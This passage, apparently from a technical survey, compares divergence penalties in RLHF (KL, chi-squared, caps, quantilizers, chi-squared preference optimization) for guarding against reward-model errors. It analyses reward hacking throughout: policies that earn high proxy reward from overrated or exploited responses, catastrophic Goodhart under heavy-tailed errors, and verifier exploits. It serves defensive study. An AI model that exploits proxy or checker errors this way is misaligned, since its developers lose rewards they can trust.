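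**Powers.** Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz to other exponents, gives

E_π[δ] − E_π0[δ] ≤ (E_π0[abs(π/π0 − 1)^α])^(1/α) · (E_π0[abs(δ − E_π0[δ])^k])^(1/k)

**Cap.** If π/π0 never exceeds 1/q, then

E_π[δ] = E_π0[(π/π0) · δ] ≤ E_π0[max(δ, 0)]/q

We can compare the bounds using the earlier policy, which raises a rare response's probability from 0.01 to 0.10. If the proxy overrates that response by 5 and rates the common one correctly, its average error is 0.05 under π0 and 0.50 under π, so it overstates the gain by 0.45.

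- Total variation: 5 · 0.09 = 0.45
- KL, with σ = 2.5: 2.5 · √(2 · 0.144) = 1.34
- χ²: 0.497 · √0.818 = 0.45
- Cap, with q = 0.1: 0.05/0.1 = 0.50, which bounds the average error under π itself

The total variation and χ² bounds are exact here because there are only two responses. With more responses, both can be loose. The KL bound is three times too high because it depends only on the range of δ, not on how rare the error is.

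### Quantilizers

The cap provides the guarantee behind quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximize a proxy. A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution π0, so q = 0.1 means sampling from the best 10%. Every action it keeps becomes up to 1/q times as likely, and the others get probability zero. No other policy under the cap has a higher average proxy reward, because a quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows before giving any to worse ones.

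According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the reference distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. If we know only that the error is never negative and averages at most ε under π0, no policy can get a better guarantee for the same proxy reward. If a policy makes some action 1/q times as likely as π0 does, the adversary can put the whole error on that action, which makes the policy's average error ε/q.

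The requirement that the error is never negative matters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the guarantee to proxies that can underrate an action by at most c. If the net error averages at most ε under π0, the average error of a quantilizer is at most

ε/q + c(1 − q)/q

With ε = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.1, this is 9. A proxy that is right on average can overrate the quantilizer's choices by 9, because underrated actions elsewhere offset the overrated ones. If errors are unbounded in both directions, no policy except π0 has any guarantee. The table therefore uses the average of max(δ, 0), in which errors cannot cancel.

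Carey also considers a proxy that may overrate actions by at most c but may underrate them without limit. The best guarantee then comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating π0, never from a quantilizer in between. In this case, the worst outcome for a mixture of the two is the weighted average of their worst outcomes, so mixing cannot beat the better one.

How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. For moderate q, best-of-n sampling satisfies the same cap without training. It can return a given response only if that response is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's probability under π0. Best-of-100 therefore multiplies the average of max(δ, 0) by at most 100.

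Caps multiply over a sequence of decisions, so an agent that quantilizes ten times in a row with q = 0.1 can make some sequences 10 billion times as likely as they are under the base distribution. If the error depends on the whole sequence, as it does when a reward model scores a finished response, a cap on each token gives very little protection. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

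Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately misleading proxies. In one, a simulated robot is supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The reference distribution came from human play. In all three games, agents that maximized the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

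Those results do not follow the theory closely. The guarantee applied only to the third game, video pinball, where the proxy never underrates an action, but quantilization did not do best there. One likely reason is too little data. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring demonstrations, and a fraction of 0.01 leaves only about 4 of the 380 demonstrations in pinball, compared with about 38 of the 3,835 in the hopping game.

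### The largest error on a rare response

Suppose an adversary makes the largest possible error on one response with reference probability p. In every class except the first two, the error is limited because the response contributes to a bounded average, as with the earlier KL limit of β log(1/p). Under χ², an error of δ on this response contributes pδ² to the mean square error, so if that mean is at most ε², pδ² is also at most ε².

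| Restriction on the error | Largest error at probability p | At p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation: range at most R | R | R |
| Reverse KL: below β | β | β |
| KL: E_π0[exp(δ/β)] ≤ 1 | β log(1/p) | 13.8β |
| χ²: E_π0[δ²] ≤ ε² | ε/√p | 1,000ε |
| Power 3: E_π0[abs(δ)^1.5] ≤ ε^1.5 | ε/p^(2/3) | 10,000ε |
| Cap: E_π0[abs(δ)] ≤ ε | ε/p | 1,000,000ε |

The KL row is in units of β because the penalty sets that limit directly, while ε describes the reward model. An equivalent error budget for KL, E_π0[exp(abs(δ)/ε)] ≤ 2, gives a limit of 13.8ε, so the difference between the rows does not come from the units.

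For a language model, p should usually be the probability of a group of responses that share a mistake, such as all answers that cite an invented court case. Individual responses are far too rare for these limits to be informative. If a response has 200 tokens, each with probability one half, its probability is 2^−200 and the χ² limit is about 10^30 ε.

Errors that large can't happen if rewards are bounded. Suppose the true and proxy rewards both lie between −10 and 10, so they differ by at most 20, and ε is 0.5. The χ² limit exceeds 20 when p is below 1 in 1,600, and the cap's limit exceeds 20 when p is below 1 in 40. Below those values of p, the adversary's set contains errors that the reward model cannot make.

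### The price of stronger protection

A penalty depends only on the density ratio, so it treats a rare, excellent response the same as a rare response that the proxy overrates. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million, and the proxy correctly scores it higher than every other response by exactly G. How large must G be before the best penalized policy gives that response half the time?

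The density ratio is then 500,000 for the rare response and about one half for the others. By the indifference property, G must equal β times the difference between the values of f′ at those two ratios.

| Penalty | Gain G needed |
|---|---|
| Total variation | β |
| Reverse KL | 2β |
| KL | 13.8β |
| χ² | 1,000,000β |
| Power 3 | 250,000,000,000β |
| Cap | No gain is enough unless q is at most 1/500,000 |

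Under a χ² penalty, a gain of 13.8β raises the response's probability only to about eight in a million. Under a total variation penalty, any gain above β makes the policy give this response every time, however rare it was.

An engineer who switches from KL to χ² would choose a new β, but this hardly changes the comparison. If the two coefficients are matched so that the same gain raises a response from 25% to 50% under either penalty, raising the one-in-a-million response to 50% still takes a gain about 30,000 times larger under χ² than under KL.

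The χ² figure here is 1,000,000β, while the error limit was 1,000ε. The two match when β is chosen for the error budget. A policy that gives the rare response half the time has a χ² divergence of about 250,000, so the earlier formula β = ε/(2√χ²) gives β = ε/1,000, which makes 1,000,000β equal to 1,000ε.

MIRI acknowledges the same trade-off for quantilizers, which reduce the benefits of unconventional strategies as well as their risks. Losing those benefits matters most when π0 rarely produces a good answer and the reward reliably distinguishes good answers from bad ones, for example when a checker can verify a solution that the model produces once in a million attempts.

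### How fast does reward error grow?

The right penalty therefore depends on how reward error grows as responses become rarer. Each time a response's probability p falls by a factor of ten, the largest error the penalty guards against rises by 2.3β under KL, by a factor of 3.2 under χ², and by a factor of 10 under a cap. It doesn't rise under total variation or reverse KL.

An engineer could test these patterns by grouping responses by their probability under π0 and having careful judges score the ones that the proxy rates highest in each group. Rare responses are hard to find this way. If a group has a total probability of one in a million, it takes about 3 million samples from π0 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one response from it.

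Estimates of ε have the same problem. An error of 1,000 on a one-in-a-million group of responses adds 1 to the mean square, but a sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing the group. A small measured ε is therefore good evidence about common responses but weak evidence about rare ones. The guarantees for learned rewards under a χ² penalty require a bound on the true mean square, which includes errors on responses the sample missed.

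Samples from a trained policy would contain many more of the responses that matter, because training has made them common. Dividing their frequencies by the density ratio converts them back to probabilities under π0. But samples from a single policy include only the errors that its training led to, and training with a different penalty might lead to others.

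## KL penalties under light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty covers a reward error only if the average of exp(δ/β) under π0 is finite, which depends on how fast extreme errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if P(δ > t) shrinks more slowly than e^(−st) for every s > 0. Power laws such as P(δ > t) = t^(−3) are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

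Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, under heavy-tailed errors, an RLHF policy can stay arbitrarily close to π0 in KL and still earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no gain in true reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### What the theorems assume

The heavy-tailed theorem requires only that the proxy reward r̂ have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under π0, and δ and r* may depend on each other in any way. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε. If r* is light-tailed, the Donsker–Varadhan formula limits how far its average can move at a given KL, and this limit goes to zero with the KL. The average true reward of these policies therefore ends up no higher than that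 of π0 as ε goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues first prove this for distributions of rewards and then extend it to language models. Appending a token to a string is deterministic, and the reward depends only on the finished string, so any distribution over finished responses corresponds to some token-by-token policy. If a policy multiplies π0's probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the reward, its KL from π0 equals the KL between the reward distributions under the two policies.

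The light-tailed theorem needs more assumptions. δ and r* must be independent and light-tailed, and r* must have no upper limit. The average true reward of the best policy then grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. This happens because exp(r̂/β) equals exp(r*/β) · exp(δ/β), and with independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of r*. The policy therefore gets the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. The error only increases the KL divergence needed to reach it. If r* and δ are both normal with variance 1, the best policy at β = 0.1 raises each of them by 10, at a KL of 100 nats. A perfect proxy would give the same true reward at 50 nats.

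Strictly speaking, this theorem requires tails lighter than exponential. An exponentially distributed error counts as light-tailed, but when β is small, the KL penalty does not keep the objective bounded, so no best policy exists.

### How a power-law error escapes the penalty

Suppose that under π0, P(δ > t) = t^(−a) for t ≥ 1, with a = 3. An error above one million then has probability 10^(−18). Now suppose a policy raises that probability to 0.001 but keeps the relative probabilities of outcomes above the threshold, and of those below it, the same as under π0.

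- Gain in proxy reward: at least 0.001 · 1,000,000 = 1,000
- KL = 0.001 · log(0.001/10^(−18)) + 0.999 · log 0.999 = 0.0335
- χ² ≈ 0.001²/10^(−18) = 10^12

The density ratio is 10^15, but KL depends on its logarithm, which is only 34.5, and the policy gives such responses only once in 1,000 times. Moving further out makes the same gain even cheaper. If the policy puts a probability of c/t on errors above t, it gains at least about c, while the KL is roughly (c/t) · log(c · t^(a−1)) and shrinks to zero as t grows. With c = 1,000:

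| Errors above | Probability under the policy | Proxy gain, at least | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^(−3) | 1,000 | 0.034 | 10^12 |
| 10^9 | 10^(−6) | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 10^15 |
| 10^12 | 10^(−9) | 1,000 | 0.00000006 | 10^18 |

With an exponential tail, P(δ > t) = e^(−t), the move in the first row would require about 1,000 nats instead of 0.034.

These policies exist, but training may not find them. Best-of-1,000 sampling from the same power law reaches an average error of only about 13.5. Reinforcement learning can reach rarer responses through a series of small shifts, but it isn't guaranteed to reach one whose probability is 10^(−18). Kwa and colleagues concede this too, and expect that training with a fixed β is more likely to send both the reward and the KL to infinity, in which case the true reward may grow too.

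They are more worried about a cap on KL, or a β that the developer keeps adjusting to hit a target KL. The cap limits how much true reward a policy can gain. Once the proxy reward is large, making exploits more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary responses does.

A model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem still matters in practice if errors follow a power law up to very large values.

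### When a chi-squared limit is enough

A χ² limit of any ordinary size rules out every row of the table. Whether it caps the gain in general depends on a. Under a limit of ρ, the policy can put a probability of about √ρ · t^(−a/2) on errors above t, which gains about

√ρ · t^(1 − a/2)

If a is below 2, the gain grows without bound as t increases. At a = 1.5 and ρ = 1, the gain is about 32 for t = 10^6 and 1,000 for t = 10^12. If a is at least 2, increasing t brings no extra gain.

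When a = 2, a policy can spread its divergence over many error sizes instead of concentrating it on the largest. If it raises probabilities in proportion to the error, up to a cutoff T, it gains about √(2ρ log T). This gain also grows without bound as T increases, but slowly, reaching only about 5 at ρ = 1 and T = 10^6. A χ² limit therefore caps the gain from every policy only when a > 2, which is when the error has finite variance. For a = 3 the standard deviation is 0.87, so at ρ = 1 no policy can gain more than 0.87 from errors.

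*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergences, which include KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. Its bound on the gain covers tails of the form exp(−t^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1 but still thinner than any power law.

Another test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising it to a power while keeping its sign. The eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561 but doesn't change the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for r*, rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and leveled off. This difference may be due partly to the strength of the penalty, not just its shape. Every run used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its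 order rises, so the higher orders restrained the policy more strongly.

The power transformation keeps the ranking, so a developer could undo it, or clip the rewards to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers routinely clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. But clipping can introduce its own error. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded with clipped profits gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

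### Light tails without independence

Kwa and colleagues show that catastrophic Goodhart can also occur without a KL penalty, when a selector picks at random among responses with r̂ above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of r* and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to that of π0 as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is thinner than every exponential, the average grows without limit.

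The second result depends heavily on the error being independent of r*. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, r* has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right when r* lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside it the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is unbiased at every value of r*, and its errors are light-tailed. But an error with standard deviation 2 reaches high values far more often than r* does, so nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre responses, those with r* between −1 and 1. As the score threshold for selection rises, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 1. (They give the limit as 0, but selection favors the mediocre responses closest to 1.) Loosening a KL penalty leads to the same limit.

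Real reward models probably violate independence. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under strong optimization, which would not happen if the errors were both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that people often dislike the features that earn undeserved reward. They say another possible explanation is that the errors of OpenAI's reward models were heavy-tailed.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

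To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law, the result settles near 1/a.

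The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for Llama's responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the Hill estimate, around 0.20 for the highest values, did not stabilize.

Because random sampling rarely reaches extremes, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings with a method that adversaries use to break safety training. The best string scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. They conclude that the reward models are consistent with light-tailed errors.

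*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) reports similar results for a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The model scored 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. A normal curve fitted to the top 20% of the scores had an R² of 0.996 for one partial answer and 0.999 for the other. Scores for nine more partial answers had similar tails.

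All of these tests measure r̂ rather than δ. The errors could be heavy-tailed even when the proxy is light-tailed if they canceled equally extreme true rewards, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. The larger problem, which also affects estimates of ε, is that 16,000 responses will usually miss a one-in-a-million group, so a distribution can look normal within the sample and follow a power law beyond it.

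Samples from π0 also leave out the responses that optimization produces. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model with raw token sequences, which can earn high scores even when they are nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's during training, and the policy's score from a second reward model rose and then fell. The light tails measured on ordinary responses therefore did not persist when the policy was trained to exploit the reward model.

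Tail estimates can err in the other direction too. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied scores from a toxicity classifier, not a reward model, and found three ways to get a false result:

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model appeared to raise its tail index (1/a for a power law) by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.
- Toxicity scores cannot exceed 1 and pile up near it, which made the tails look very heavy, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. On a scale without this ceiling, they were light.
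- Two models seemed to have different tails at one of five cutoffs for what counted as the tail, and at none of the others.

Zhou calculates that a test needs at least 1,570 tail observations per model to detect a difference of 0.1 between two indices, or about 31,400 samples per model if the tail is the top 5%. By the same formula, an index near zero estimated from the 800 highest of the 16,000 Starling scores would have a standard error of about 0.035. A power law with a = 3 has an index of 0.33, so it would have been easy to detect if it already held in the top 5%. The raw Starling scores have no ceiling, so the second problem does not affect them.

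### Best-of-Tails

Instead of choosing one divergence in advance, a developer could estimate the tail for each prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, do this when selecting among sampled responses, without any training. Their method draws N responses, scores them on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks one at random with weights

[1 + (α − 1) · r̂/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r̂/λ), as under a KL penalty. At α = 2 it is linear in r̂, as under a χ² penalty. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets more weight than one that scores 0.5: 148 times as much in the KL limit, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times at α = 2.

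To set α, the method applies a Hill estimator to the distance between the top scores and the maximum of 1. The estimate κ is large when many responses score close to 1. Then

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ0)

where κ0 is the median estimate across prompts. A typical prompt gets α = 1.5, and a larger κ moves the method toward χ².

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, but they use the term quite differently from Kwa and colleagues. Their rewards are bounded, and a heavy tail means that many responses score near the maximum. Cautious optimization makes sense in that case because the proxy reward can't increase much further. When top scores are rare, which they call a light tail, the method optimizes more aggressively. This helps if the rare high-scoring responses are really good, and does harm if the proxy overrates them. The estimator uses only r̂, so it can't distinguish these cases.

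The experiments compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-n, exponential weighting and the χ² method on two mathematics benchmarks, multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, and a set of general instructions, using up to 1,024 samples per prompt. With enough samples, best-of-n and exponential weighting raised the proxy score while accuracy fell. The χ² method avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak accuracy than the χ² method and mostly avoided the decline.

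This is good evidence for a weighting between the two, but weaker evidence that the tail estimate is what helps. At α = 2, the formula can multiply a response's probability by at most 1 divided by the average score, however small λ is. With an average of 0.5, it can at most double the probability, so some of the benefit may come from less extreme caution. The tail estimate is also noisy. It uses the top √N scores, which is 32 of 1,024 but only 7 of 50, and with 7 scores its standard error is nearly 40% of its value. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples smaller than 50.

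### KL penalties in 2026

The KL penalty is still standard when the reward comes from a learned model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also calls it "ubiquitous" in training for reasoning. The penalty's actual strength can differ from its coefficient β, because programs estimate the KL from samples and some use the estimate in a way that biases the gradient, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

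Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on post-training, says in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the first RLHF project on language models adjusted β by up to 2% per step to keep the KL near a target. He says developers now mostly use a small fixed β, such as 0.05, or no KL penalty at all. The recipes for GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, all omit the penalty.

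One reason to drop the KL penalty is that a checker whose output is 0 or 1 can be wrong by at most 1, so power-law errors cannot occur. Another is that the penalty holds back learning on hard problems. Suppose π0 solves a problem once in a million attempts and a correct answer earns 1. The best policy under the penalty solves it 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05, but only 2% of the time at β = 0.1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that dropped the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The GLM-5 developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the TMax developers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

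The third reason, which has little to do with reward errors, is that in long tasks with many tool calls, the policy being updated drifts away from the slightly older copy that generated the samples. The programs that generate text and compute updates can also assign different probabilities to the same token. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, consider controlling this drift essential for stable training. In TMax, instability was absent in tasks under 5 turns and grew once tasks took more than 10. Several recipes therefore limit divergence from the policy that produced the samples but not from π0. This keeps each update small, but many small updates can still move the policy far from the responses on which the reward was checked.

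Dropping the penalty can also reduce the variety of correct answers, even when the checker is perfect. With a 0-or-1 reward, a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which preserves their relative probabilities under π0. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies its correct answers.

Checkers also make mistakes, such as accepting a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, since it doesn't depend on which of the accepted answers are correct. The penalty keeps exploits rare only if they are rare under π0 and the KL stays small. An exploit that appears in 1 of 1,000 responses from π0 can rise to at most about 4% of responses at a KL of 0.1, but to about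 80% at a KL of 5.

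## Chi-squared penalties when the reward model is accurate on average

A χ² penalty protects against any reward error whose variance under π0 is at most ε², and ordinary reward modeling gives a reason to expect ε to be small. Huang and colleagues use this to build a training method for language models. They prove that a KL penalty cannot match the method's guarantee when the fitted reward is used without modification.

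### What fitting on samples from π0 guarantees

Suppose r* is among the candidate reward functions. Both responses in each comparison come from π0, so a candidate that mispredicts choices on pairs that π0 often produces will fit the data worse than r* does, and enough comparisons eliminate it. A standard theorem on maximum likelihood makes this precise. With n comparisons, and with high probability,

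E[(δ(y) − δ(y′))²] ≤ constant · log(number of candidates) / n

where y and y′ are independent draws from π0. For independent draws, the left side is exactly 2 Var_π0(δ), so the theorem bounds the budget of the χ² adversary.

The bound covers even responses that nobody compared. Since 10,000 comparisons contain 20,000 responses, a group of responses missing from all of them very likely has a probability below 0.00015. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, errors on that group then add at most 0.015 to the mean squared error.

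The constant is much less reassuring because it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators pick the better response 99.75% of the time at a reward gap of 6 and 99.91% at a gap of 7, so comparisons provide little information about errors in large gaps. In the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, the constant includes a factor of e^(4R) for rewards between 0 and R, which is about 485 million at R = 5. They note that all earlier results for the Bradley–Terry model also have an exponential factor. The theorem shows how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it can't replace measuring ε.

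### Why the trained policy's own divergence drops out

Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes E_π[r̂] − βχ²(π‖π0), and let π be any policy to compare it with, such as one that does well under r*. For any policy, the proxy misjudges the gain over π0 by at most ε√χ², the bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With x = √χ²(π̂‖π0),

true gain of π̂ ≥ (proxy gain of π̂ − βx²) + (βx² − εx)

The first bracket is the objective that π̂ maximizes, so it is at least the proxy gain of π minus βχ²(π‖π0). The second bracket is a quadratic in x and never falls below −ε²/(4β), however far π̂ has moved. Applying the ε√χ² bound once more, to π, gives

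true gain of π − true gain of π̂ ≤ ε√χ²(π‖π0) + βχ²(π‖π0) + ε²/(4β)

With the best β, the right side is 2ε√χ²(π‖π0). Suppose π picks at random from the best tenth of π0's responses, so that its χ² divergence is 9. The trained policy is then at most 6ε worse than π.

The argument fails with a KL penalty because the second bracket becomes β KL(π̂‖π0) − ε√χ²(π̂‖π0), which can be negative. If π̂ produces a response half the time and π0 produces it once in a million samples, KL is 6.2 and √χ² is 500. At β = ε the bracket is then about −494ε, and it decreases without bound as the response becomes rarer under π0.

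Huang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a policy π by 1 + χ²(π‖π0), the average density ratio over that policy's responses. Their method comes within d of π after (1 + χ²(π‖π0))/d² comparisons, up to constants and logarithms. This requirement is called single-policy coverage, because the data need to cover only π, the policy against which the method is judged. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), methods that optimize a plain estimate generally need data that cover every candidate policy. Pessimism, which means scoring a policy lower where there is little data about it, relaxes this requirement to single-policy coverage.

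The best β depends on the divergence of the comparison policy, which is unknown in advance. Setting β = ε/2 whatever the divergence gives a bound of ε(1 + √χ²)²/2. This is 8ε when χ² = 9, compared with 6ε for the best β, and about 60ε when χ² = 99, compared with about 20ε. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

### χ²-Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty the best policy satisfies

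r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels in reward differences, so DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π/π0) and chooses π to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

For another divergence, f′(π/π0) replaces the logarithm. But a pure χ² penalty can reduce a low-scoring response's probability to zero, which is compatible with any sufficiently low reward, so the policy no longer determines the reward. Huang and colleagues solve this by mixing in KL, whose logarithm goes to −∞ as the ratio z = π/π0 goes to zero, so that no finite reward can remove a response entirely. Their penalty is β KL + (β/2)χ², and the logarithm in DPO becomes the link function

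φ(z) = z + log z

This is the main change, and the resulting method is χ²-Preference Optimization, or χPO. The loss also clips differences in the implied rewards to a range of ±2R. The KL term is needed only to make the substitution valid, and giving it any positive weight up to 1 yields the same guarantee. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same mixture in a variant of a method that also uses numerical ratings.

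The link φ behaves like the logarithm for small z and is nearly linear for large z. At z = 1,000, the logarithm is 6.9 and φ is 1,006.9, so the same ratio requires a far higher implied reward under the mixed penalty than under KL. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the mixed penalty never multiplies a response's probability by more than 1 + R/β. Under KL, the factor can approach e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

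### Four actions and an unlucky dataset

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice among four actions and only two candidate reward functions. With n = 1,000 comparisons, the example looks like this:

| Action | Probability under π0 | True reward | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

With probability about 14%, neither B nor C appears in the data. Both candidates then fit equally well, and the fitting step may return the wrong one. No method can find B in this case, but a sensible one should still do about as well as always choosing A, which the data cover well.

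The next table shows what happens when the fit returns the wrong candidate. The loss is 0.5, the true reward of always choosing A, minus the trained policy's true reward.

| β | KL: probability of C | KL: loss | χPO: probability of C | χPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.99% | 0.500 | 0.8% | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.478 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.067 | 0.3% | 0.022 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.030 | 0.2% | 0.067 |
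| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.135 | 0.1% | 0.188 |

With a small β, the KL policy puts nearly all its probability on C, an action that nobody compared. With a large β, it avoids C but stays too close to π0 and wastes half its choices on D. A small β is safe for the χPO policy because the linear part of the link keeps C rare. Its best loss is about a tenth of the best loss under KL.

The KL policy at β = 0.05 also gives A only 4% of the time, compared with 50% under π0. D becomes rarer too, so training has lowered the probability of every action in the data. Researchers have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses in real language models.

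This example alone does not rule out KL. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss stays large for every β up to 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 here. But at β = 1/log n, the KL policy loses only about 1/√n, no worse than the rate the χPO theorem guarantees. They use a more elaborate construction to show that KL can fail at every β. They also prove that DPO can still fail with a popular repair, an added term that rewards imitating π0's responses.

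### Results on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, in evaluations they call "preliminary". The policy was a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged whether its summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the percentage of wins, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
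| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the top row, which is a standard setup for DPO, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate collapses, while χPO still wins about half the time.

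At the same β, though, χPO has a stronger penalty than DPO, because it adds (β/2)χ² to the DPO penalty, and the χPO policies did stay closer to π0 in KL. A developer who tunes β and stops early would compare the best settings, 56.5% and 55.8%, and see no clear difference. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is less sensitive than DPO to a badly chosen β, but it doesn't show that χPO produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

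### The same penalty at sampling time

A developer can also apply a χ² penalty without training anything. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes a reward model whose mean squared error under π0 is at most ε² on a given prompt, and asks how best to use N sampled responses.

In best-of-N sampling, a larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but it also raises the upper limit on the density ratio, which equals N. The bound on the error under the selected policy is therefore about ε√N, and Huang, Block and colleagues construct cases where the true reward falls short by nearly that much. Even with the ideal N, the worst-case shortfall is of order ε^(2/3). No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ε√(1 + χ²(π‖π0)) against every comparison policy π with a given level of coverage, but for small ε this lower bound is much smaller than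 best-of-N's worst-case shortfall.

Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches that limit up to a constant factor. It aims at the best policy under a penalty of (β/2)χ²,

π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose π0 gives ten responses equally often, with proxy rewards 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and β is 0.1. Then λ is 0.6, and the four best responses get probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the best response would get 63%, and best-of-N with a large N would return it nearly every time.

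The algorithm estimates λ from a batch of samples and then uses rejection sampling on new samples, accepting each in turn with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, it always accepts a response with reward 1.0, accepts responses at the next three reward levels with probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%, and rejects the rest. If it rejects all N samples, it returns one more draw from π0.

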